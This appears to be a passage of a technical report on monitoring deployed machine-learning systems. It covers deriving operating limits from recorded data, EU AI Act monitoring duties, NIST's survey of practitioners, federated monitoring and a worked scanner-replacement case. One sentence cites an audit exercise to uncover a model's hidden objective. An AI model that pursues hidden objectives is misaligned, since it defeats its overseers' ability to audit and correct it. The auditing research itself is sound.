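To recognise new conditions, the assessor has to return to the monitors described earlier, such as a two-sample test that compares recent inputs with each known data environment. These can work only if the conditions affect the inputs. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) checks this for groups in training data using mutual information, which measures how much an input feature reveals about the group. It treats a group as recognisable if at least one feature provides 0.05 nats, a unit of information.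 In data from gas sensors, many channels carried information about the batch of measurements, and their combined score was 7.79. In MetroPT-3, another industrial dataset, fewer channels contributed and the score was 1.15. Each score adds up the information from several features and may count some of it more than once, so the scores are better for comparison than as totals.

Even if a monitor flags a third hospital's photographs as new, it can't show whether the ruler has the same relationship to the diagnosis there as at hospitals A and B. Checking that requires the diagnoses that go with the third hospital's photographs.

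Once these labels arrive, the developer may want to retrain the model with the new hospital's data. Standard IRM needs data from all the hospitals at once, which may be impossible if the earlier ones have not allowed the developer to keep their records. Alesiani and colleagues found that existing methods, including those designed to learn tasks in succession, failed to identify stable features when data environments arrived one after another. Their alternative summarises the earlier hospitals' data in a probability distribution over the model's parameters and updates that distribution with each new hospital. In their experiments it matched or outperformed earlier methods in most cases, but it still requires knowing when one hospital's data end and the next one's begin.

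## Deriving operating limits from recorded data

Sometimes an operator has recorded the conditions of past use, but nobody has written down the operating limits. An airline may have logged the speed, altitude and visibility of every landing for years without any document specifying which combinations its landing system was meant for. The task is then to draw a boundary around the recorded combinations so that an assessor can tell whether a new one lies inside. The result is an operational design domain (ODD) derived from data instead of engineers' expectations.

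### Ranges, hulls and one-class classifiers

Experts usually write an ODD as a list of ranges. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) started from aviation standards to set the ranges for the runway-finding task described earlier. For example, the aircraft may be up to 4 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline, and its nose may point anywhere from level to 8 degrees down.

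Experts can overlook requirements when they set operating limits. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) imagine a take-off system specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. Either the engineers never meant to cover cargo aircraft or they forgot a requirement, and they may not notice the gap until they look at flight records.

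Setting a separate range for each condition also permits every combination of values within those ranges. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) still relies on experts, but they also state how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, such as that summer is warmer than winter. Software then builds a Bayesian network from this information. The network can include conditions that have never occurred, which a method based only on records cannot do.

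The simplest way to get a boundary from records is to take their convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull can be too large if the points lie on a circle, because it includes the empty middle, as *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out. It can also be too small when there are more variables than records, because a new point then almost never falls inside it, according to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020).

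A one-class classifier learns a boundary from examples of a single kind, here the recorded conditions, and the boundary can curve inwards or split into separate pieces. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, compared a one-class support vector machine (SVM) with the hull. They trained neural networks on eight sets of points and searched inside each boundary for the network's lowest prediction. This is a severe test because the search tends to find places where the network's predictions are too low. On a banana-shaped set, the hull included the empty bend, where the search found a point whose prediction was off by 8.52. With the SVM, the error was 0.11. On two oval sets, the boundaries did about equally well.

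Gaps like the one in the banana example also occur in industrial data. The same team examined about 10,000 records from a sulphur-recovery plant in Italy and found several holes and a separate cluster. A hull would have hidden all of these.

### The kernel method step by step

Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and want a boundary that a certification authority could accept. The same records should therefore always give the same boundary, whatever order they arrive in. Their method has five steps:

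1. Set aside some randomly chosen records for later. Among the rest, merge those that the sensors could not have told apart.
2. Treat each remaining record as an anchor and give it a kernel, a smooth bump that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The height of the bump at a new point is the point's local affinity to that anchor.
3. Combine the local affinities into one overall affinity.
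4. Check the overall affinity at any points known to lie outside the permitted conditions. Where it is too high, shrink the kernels responsible.
5. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose the threshold above which a point counts as inside.

For a single variable, the local affinity of a point x to anchor x_i is

α_i(x) = exp[−(x − x_i)² / (2σ_i²)]

where σ_i is the width of the kernel. The affinity is 0.61 at one width from the anchor and 0.14 at two. Apart from a very small lower limit, the width follows the rule

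σ_i² = ln N · d̃² · exp(−γ · d_i / d̃)

Here N is the number of anchors, d_i is the distance from anchor i to its nearest neighbour, d̃ is the median of these distances and γ is a constant, normally 1. With 1,000 anchors, a typical anchor gets a width of about 1.6 d̃, but one whose nearest neighbour is three times as far away as usual gets only about 0.6 d̃. A lone landing in fog therefore covers a smaller range of conditions than one of many landings in clear weather.

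The overall affinity is

α(x) = 1 − Π_i [1 − α_i(x)]

Suppose a planned landing resembles two past ones, with local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, and all other anchors are too far away to matter. The overall affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the landing is inside the region, although neither past landing would have been enough by itself. Ten anchors with an affinity of 0.12 each would also be enough, since 1 − 0.88¹⁰ is about 0.72, even though each is about two widths away. Repeated records would inflate the affinity in the same way, so the method merges them.

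Now suppose that the same combination of conditions had led to a near miss, and that the developer allows known outside points an affinity of at most 0.3. The method finds the kernel with the largest local affinity at that point, multiplies its σ² by a fixed factor, and repeats until the overall affinity is within the limit. With a factor of one half, each step squares that kernel's local affinity. The 0.6 becomes 0.36, the 0.5 becomes 0.25, the 0.36 becomes 0.13 and the 0.25 becomes 0.06. After four steps the overall affinity is 0.18 and the method stops. Christensen and colleagues prove that it always stops after a finite number of steps. However, harmless conditions near those two anchors also lose affinity.

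The developer sets the threshold last. If the developer accepts wrongly excluding 5% of normal operation and has set aside 199 records, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them, because 0.05 × (199 + 1) = 10. A future record then has at most a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, provided it comes from the same kind of operation as the 199. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 records. This guarantee limits wrong exclusions but not how many unsuitable conditions the region includes.

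### Synthetic benchmarks

To measure accuracy, the team used five artificial regions with known boundaries. It drew 1,000 anchors from each region and tested the methods on 100,000 points in and around it. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every point inside the region above every point outside it.

| Method | Square without one corner | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five-dimensional region |
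|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture (a few bell-shaped clusters) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Distance to the nearest anchors | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class SVM | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

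The kernel method clearly beats the hull on the two discs and the banana, but the Gaussian mixture beats it on all five regions. Measuring the distance to the nearest anchors does almost exactly as well, and it doesn't depend on the order of the records either. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that their method is the most accurate. Its explicit treatment of known outside points and its mathematical guarantees are stronger arguments for it. The SVM's poor score on the banana may be due to its settings, since Schweidtmann and colleagues' SVM performed well on a similar shape.

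A method that ranks points well still needs a suitable threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the kernel method accepted 86% of the points outside the five-dimensional region because many weak affinities added up. With thresholds set from held-out records, it rejected between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points in tests on the square, the ring and the five-dimensional region. The rate of wrong exclusions stayed close to the chosen 1%, 5% or 10%.

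### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The aviation test used two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. Both use neural networks in place of tables that need too much memory for current aircraft computers. For the vertical system, the team had 622,110 anchors from earlier experiments. Each anchor recorded the difference in altitude, the aircraft's own rate of climb, the time until the two aircraft would be closest, and the previous advice. The horizontal system had 385,925 anchors with seven variables.

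The team compared the derived regions with the published ranges for each system, using a million test points and the most permissive threshold it evaluated.

| System | Accepted points that were within the published ranges | Points within the published ranges that the method accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 100.0% | 63.3% |
| Horizontal | 99.5% | 65.5% |

The method thus included almost no conditions outside the range the systems were designed for, but it left out more than a third of that range because the earlier experiments had never covered it. More records of the same kind would probably not help, because the vertical system's figures were practically the same with only 5,000 anchors.

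The published ODDs are plain ranges without any dependence between variables, so this comparison can't show whether the method captures such dependence. To test that, the team cut a hole in the vertical system's region, where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of the test points in the hole. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when the team also supplied examples of outside points. The hole is useful as a test of geometry, but it would be a strange operating limit, because a pilot needs collision advice most when another aircraft is that close.

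Different methods can also produce very different regions from the same records. Christensen and colleagues compared their method with seven alternatives for the vertical system. The overlap between their region and each alternative ranged from 25% to 79% of the total area the two covered. An assessor who receives a data-derived ODD should therefore ask how much of the boundary comes from the choice of method rather than the records.

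### What the convergence result assumes

Christensen and colleagues prove that their region approaches the true one as records accumulate. If R* is the true region and R_N the one derived from N anchors, the volume of the points that belong to only one of them shrinks to zero:

volume(R_N △ R*) → 0

The proof requires the kernels to narrow as anchors accumulate, as they do under the width rule above. With fixed widths, the weak affinities of more and more anchors push the boundary outwards. In a test on a square 10 units wide, adding anchors with fixed widths moved the farthest wrongly accepted point from 1.0 to 3.4 units outside the region. With narrowing kernels, the farthest such point ended up 0.1 units outside.

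The proof also assumes that R* has a finite size and a reasonably regular edge, and that the records fall independently and evenly across it. Records in real logs are neither independent nor evenly spread. For example, an airliner spends hours at cruising altitude but only minutes near the ground, and two records taken a second apart are almost identical. The theorem doesn't cover merging near-identical records or shrinking kernels around points known to lie outside R*.

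Most importantly, R* is the region that the records come from. If an airline never lands in fog, recording another million landings will only define that gap in the region more precisely. The method will also include conditions that are too dangerous in the region it converges on, if the airline regularly lands in them.

### Past use and safety

Recorded data shows the conditions in which a system has operated, which can differ from those in which it is safe. One uneventful landing in fog is weak evidence of safety. As with the 300 "normal" chest X-rays earlier, it takes about 300 independent landings without a failure to limit the likely failure rate to about 1%. The affinity does not reflect this difference, because the method merges repeated records and counts a combination of conditions that occurred once as much as one that occurred 300 times. The software does keep the number of merged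 records, and an assessor should check it.

Even a long record without failures loses much of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's winter record supports a safety claim for summer in the same city. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most cautious reading of that belief, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

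Christensen and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that the affinity does not determine whether a condition is intrinsically unsafe, that safety targets must be decided separately, and that their comparison of regions does not replace expert review. They require the anchors to be documented records of operation that belongs inside the ODD, so someone has to judge which past operation was acceptable before the method starts. The safety argument depends on that judgement, and the method only extends it to neighbouring conditions.

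Known outside points help with dangers that somebody has already met, but not with a condition that nobody measured. If the logs contain speed and altitude but not ice on the wings, an icy flight at an ordinary speed and altitude gets a high affinity. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for such data, which lie within the stated limits but would be outside them if the ODD had included one more variable.

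The records can occasionally show that a variable is missing. If the same measured values appear both as an anchor and as a known outside point, the method cannot run, and the conflict suggests that an unrecorded variable distinguished the normal flight from the dangerous one. But such a conflict can appear only after something has gone wrong, so experts still have to choose the variables beforehand by analysing the hazards.

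A data-derived region is therefore more useful for checking an expert's ODD than for replacing it. If the records include conditions outside the written limits, as with the cargo aircraft, operators are using the system in a way that nobody approved. The written limits may also include conditions that don't appear in the records, which the developer can test next because no recorded experience supports including them.

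### The region as a live monitor

In operation, a monitor of operating conditions would use the region instead of hand-written ranges. It would measure the current conditions, calculate their affinity and compare it with the threshold. Because the affinity falls gradually, Christensen and colleagues suggest warning zones. For example, a landing system could alert the pilot at 0.8 and hand over control at 0.7. Affinities are not probabilities, so 0.8 does not mean that a landing is 80% likely to go well.

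With many anchors, the affinity has to be calculated on a logarithmic scale. In the vertical system's test, ordinary computer arithmetic rounded it to exactly 1 for 26% of the points, so no warning zone could have distinguished between them. The team instead adds the logarithms of 1 − α_i, which preserves the differences.

Speed should rarely be a problem. On a powerful desktop computer, checking 10,000 points against 600,000 anchors took 3.2 seconds, or about 0.3 milliseconds per point. Using only the 512 nearest anchors halved the time but changed 3.2% of the decisions, all towards rejection, because leaving out anchors can only lower the affinity.

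False alarms are a bigger concern. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly excludes 5% of normal conditions would give false alarms for about 180 seconds of every hour. Some would come from how the method measures distance. In the horizontal system, bearings of 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but the kernels place them at opposite ends of the scale.

The operator also has to decide whether new records become anchors. If every accepted flight became an anchor, a flight at the edge of the region would extend the region slightly, and the boundary could gradually move outwards without anyone approving the change. Christensen and colleagues leave controlled updates to future work. Until then, it seems safer to keep the region fixed and have someone review new records before adding them.

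It is also unknown how many of a model's errors such a monitor would catch. The aviation tests compared regions with one another and did not measure whether the networks gave worse advice outside them. Dario and colleagues point out that monitors of operating conditions may miss a model's failures within the permitted limits. A better-shaped region might exclude more of these failures, but a developer would have to run the model on both sides of the boundary to show this.

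## What assessors must track and how they respond

A hospital or an airline can build every monitor described so far and still not know who must respond to an alarm, or how. The EU's AI Act will make part of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Most other guidance on monitoring inputs is advice, research or proposals.

### Duties in the EU AI Act

The Act divides the work between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. A hospital that buys a mammography system is a deployer.

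*Article 13* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act requires the provider to state in the instructions for use the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The provider must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse, the hardware the system needs, and its maintenance, including software updates. Specifications for the input data are compulsory only "when appropriate". If the provider knows that a new scanner model raises the scores, that is surely a known circumstance that affects accuracy, and the instructions should mention it.

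The system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its life. *Article 12* in the Commission's edition lists three purposes for these logs: identifying possible risks or substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system, and helping the deployer monitor it. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not mention scanner models or firmware versions, although an assessor often can't trace a jump in scores without them.

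*Article 26* in the Commission's edition requires deployers to follow the instructions and use them to monitor the system. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. Nessler and colleagues found that phrase too vague for testers when it appeared in the draft Act. Deployers also differ in how much control they have over the data. A hospital chooses its scanners and imaging protocols, but a clinic whose patients send phone photographs does not choose the phones.

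A deployer that has reason to think a system may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A change in the inputs alone does not trigger this duty. The article sets no threshold, so deployers must judge when a change has become a risk.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is too short for some of the checks described earlier. Comparing this July with last July takes a year of records, and the NHS mammography study counted cancers found up to 39 months after screening. The article also requires the period to suit the intended purpose, so a screening service arguably has to keep its logs much longer, unless data-protection law prevents it.

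*Article 72*, in the Commission's edition, covers the provider's own monitoring. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A provider that only waits for complaints would not comply. But the article doesn't specify how to measure performance when correct answers arrive late, and it doesn't require providers to compare new inputs with the test data.

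### Dates and exemptions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have applied.

| What applies | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
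| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent requirements for AI in machinery, under separate machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including existing ones | By 2 August 2030 |

Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, the original date for its chapter. But the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the article probably has little practical effect yet.

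Other systems already on the market before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. This rule does not account for input-data mismatch, so a system stays exempt even if a hospital replaces every scanner, because the AI's design has not changed. Retraining the model to suit the new scanners might end the exemption, which gives the provider a reason not to retrain it.

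The duties for medical devices could change before they start. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed making the EU's medical-device rules the primary framework for these products. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The AI Act affects aviation indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

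### Advice, research and proposals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a research programme on this subject. The three projects in the FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* concern out-of-distribution inputs, drift in data and performance, and evaluation across several hospitals. The programme is meant to produce tools for manufacturers and clinicians, but nobody is required to use them.

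The table compares it with the AI Act and with guidance from earlier sections: EASA's aviation guidance, the University of York's AMLAS assurance method, and the radiology societies' joint statement.

| Guidance and status | Use | Capture equipment | Surroundings | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: binding, mostly from 2027 and 2028 | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Input specifications "when appropriate" | Circumstances that may affect accuracy | Which statistics to track, and when to raise an alarm |
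| FDA programme: research | Changes in patient populations | Changes in acquisition systems and protocols | Differences between clinical sites | Who must monitor |
| EASA: guidance, with rules in preparation | An operational domain for the whole system | Sensor parameters, such as brightness and blur | Ranges and distributions of operating conditions | How to define the domains |
| AMLAS: voluntary method | Assumptions about how people use the output | Assumptions based on the sensors' capabilities | Assumptions such as daylight | Which assumptions are important |
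| Radiology societies: advice | Patient demographics | Manufacturer, protocol and dose, with new validation after a relevant change | Not among the records it suggests | How to tell apart two models from one manufacturer |

The law is vaguest about what "monitoring" means, which is where hospitals need the most detail. A hospital could use the radiology societies' list to define the term in its contract with a provider, adding the device model and software version to that list.

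### What practitioners told NIST

In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues document the obstacles to monitoring AI systems after release. They began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, attended by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers.

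The team chose some participants for their expertise and relied on notes instead of recordings. The results therefore show which problems specialists know about, but not how common those problems are. The team sorted monitoring into six categories, and the new examples in the last column apply them to a mammography system.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | The recall rate after a change of scanner |
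| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Images that never reach the model |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality? | How often radiologists overrule it |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Images that someone has altered |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether the hospital keeps its logs long enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether screening finds more cancers across the population |

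None of the six categories is specifically for input-data mismatch. Drift falls under functionality, misuse under security, and questions about who uses a system under human factors. The work focuses on generative AI, and none of the gaps and barriers it lists concerns a change of camera or scanner. A hospital that used the six categories as a checklist could easily overlook changes to its equipment.

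Several of the gaps match problems described in earlier sections. Participants found drift hard to detect and lacked good labelled data to measure performance against. They wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Logs were often scattered across many computers. One participant said people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results, even though recording it is extremely important.

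Another participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Better statistics cannot settle this, because a hospital that buys a drift detector still has to decide for itself who may switch the AI off.

Participants also described the cost of thorough monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people who can do it. One reported waiting months for permission to start field studies. Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and one described outside evaluations as "often one-off events". NIST's *New Report*, which announced the findings, calls the area "vast and fragmented".

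Rao and colleagues did not measure how many organisations monitor their systems. Some radiologists in the interview study mentioned earlier did not monitor theirs, and the breast-screening service in Aberdeen could not act on its vendor's advice to recalibrate.

### Who can see the data

Comparing new inputs with the test data requires access to both, which often nobody has. The provider holds the training and test data, the deployer holds the current inputs and equipment logs, and an outside auditor may have none of these.

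Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. An auditor checking a model's inputs rather than its goals depends on that access even more directly, because the check compares today's photographs with the training photographs.

The law only partly closes this gap. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Rao and colleagues note that providers may have promised business customers not to share their information. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could help a provider check whether a skin classifier works on all skin tones. But no other party may access data processed on this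 legal basis, so the provider could not simply pass them to an auditor. Regulators have stronger powers. For example, the EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and to retain relevant data.

A provider could solve part of the problem by publishing summaries with the instructions for use, giving the share of test images in each range of brightness, patient age and model score. A hospital could then run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against these figures without seeing the test images. The result would be approximate, because the hospital can compare the cumulative distributions of grouped data only at the edges of the ranges. Maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier that separates old inputs from new would not work with these summaries, since both need the individual inputs or their features.

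### Federated monitoring across hospitals

In federated monitoring, each hospital analyses its data locally and shares only the results. Suppose ten hospitals use the same mammography system, and each screens 1,000 women a month. Each hospital counts how many of the system's scores fall into each of 50 ranges and sends the counts to a coordinator every month. The coordinator compares each hospital's counts with its past counts and with those of the other nine.

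Suppose one hospital installs a scanner that raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true KS gap at that hospital is about 0.12. The alarm threshold is 0.061 for a single hospital and about 0.077 after correcting for ten tests, so the monitor will very probably detect the change. In the pooled scores, the gap is a tenth as large, about 0.012. This is below the threshold of 0.019 for 10,000 women, so a monitor that checked only the pooled scores would probably miss the change.

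Comparing each hospital separately also helps to find the cause. If one hospital's scores jump while the other nine stay the same, a seasonal effect or a general software update probably isn't the cause. If all ten jump on the same day, the assessor should look first at the model.

Pooling is more useful for labels, because ten cancers at one hospital are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If the system finds 90 of 100 cancers across all ten hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 82% to 95%. But the pooled sensitivity is an average across hospitals, and the system could do much worse at one with an unsuitable scanner.

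Hospitals that share counts need a minimum group size, because a range that contains one very old patient may identify her. They also have to agree on names for devices and protocols, or the coordinator will mistake a difference in labelling for a difference in equipment. An outside auditor has to trust the counts, but can at least ask each hospital to run its software on a set of files with known scores.

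The hospitals must also agree on how long to keep the data. In the federated chest X-ray service described earlier, the platform deleted one trust's monitoring data too soon.

### From an alarm to a decision

An assessor who receives an alarm can work through five steps:

1. **Confirm the alarm.** Check that the monitor received complete data without duplicates, then repeat the comparison on fresh inputs. If an error could cause serious harm, restrict the system first and investigate afterwards.
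2. **Find what changed.** Compare the date of the alarm with the records of users, equipment and surroundings. Split the inputs by device, site and type of user to see where the change is concentrated.
3. **Label a sample.** Draw random cases from the affected inputs and some from the unaffected ones. Include cases that the model classified as harmless, because its missed errors are among them.
4. **Choose a response.** Decide beforehand who has the authority to do this.
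5. **Record the decision,** including a decision to do nothing.

The response depends on what the second and third steps reveal.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor or its data feed failed | Repair it, and check the inputs it missed |
| The inputs changed, but labelled cases show no loss of performance | Keep the system running, and update the reference if the change is permanent |
| The scores moved, but the model still ranks cases well | Recalibrate the scores or the threshold for the affected equipment |
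| Errors increased in one group, place or condition | Restrict use there |
| Errors increased across the intended use, and enough new labelled data exist | Retrain the model, and test it again before use |
| The errors are dangerous, and no restriction would reliably prevent them | Withdraw the system |

A hospital will often restrict a system until the provider has retrained it, because restricting it takes minutes and retraining may take months. An alarm caused by misuse may need none of the technical remedies. If an insurer is sending applicants' photographs to a skin app, the provider should close the insurer's account and leave the model as it is.

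### A replaced scanner

Suppose a clinic screens 250 women a week on each of two mammography machines, A and B, and its AI system recommends recalling 6% of the women screened on either machine. The clinic then replaces machine B. Over the next two weeks, the AI recommends recalling 55 of the 500 women screened on the new machine (11%) and 31 of the 500 screened on machine A (6.2%).

With a true rate of 6%, there would normally be between 20 and 40 recalls in 500 women, so 55 is hard to explain by chance. The clinic checks that the 55 recalls belong to 55 different women. It then reruns the model on stored images, which get the same scores as before, so the model has not changed. Until the clinic understands the cause, two radiologists read every mammogram from machine B without the AI.

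Next, the clinic compares the women examined on each machine. Their ages and the share of first-time visitors are similar, but images of the clinic's calibration phantom score higher on the new machine than on the old one. The machine is therefore the likely cause.

The clinic still needs to know whether the AI can tell cancers from healthy tissue on the new images. The two radiologists find three cancers among the 500 women, and the AI had flagged all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 29% to 100%. At this rate the clinic would need more than a year to collect 100 cancers, so it asks the provider and other hospitals for results from the same scanner model. Suppose they have 100 confirmed cancers, and the AI ranks these cancers above healthy cases as reliably as it did on the old scanner.

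The clinic can then recalibrate by setting a separate threshold for machine B, just low enough for 30 of the 500 women, or 6%, to exceed it. Because this threshold is an estimate, the clinic checks it on the next 1,000 women. If the true recall rate is 6%, about 45 to 75 of them should exceed the threshold. After only 250 women, the expected range would be 8 to 22, and a true rate of 8% would usually also produce a count in that range.

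A clinic may not be free to change the threshold. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list any changes the provider settled in advance, and these could include a rule for adjusting the threshold for new scanners. A clinic expecting a new scanner should ask for such a rule before the scanner arrives, so that recalibration does not have to wait for approval.

If the labelled cases had shown that the AI ranked cancers poorly on the new images, changing the threshold would not have helped. The clinic would have limited the AI to machine A while the provider retrained it. If machine A had also been due for replacement, the clinic would have had to withdraw the AI until the new version passed its tests.

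The record of the decision should include the date of the replacement, the device model and software version, the recall rates on both machines, the phantom results, and the source of the 100 labelled cancers. It should also give both thresholds, the name of the person who approved the change, and the date of the next check. The clinic should keep this record and the original scores for more than three years where the law allows, because some of the cancers the AI missed will be found only at the next round of screening.
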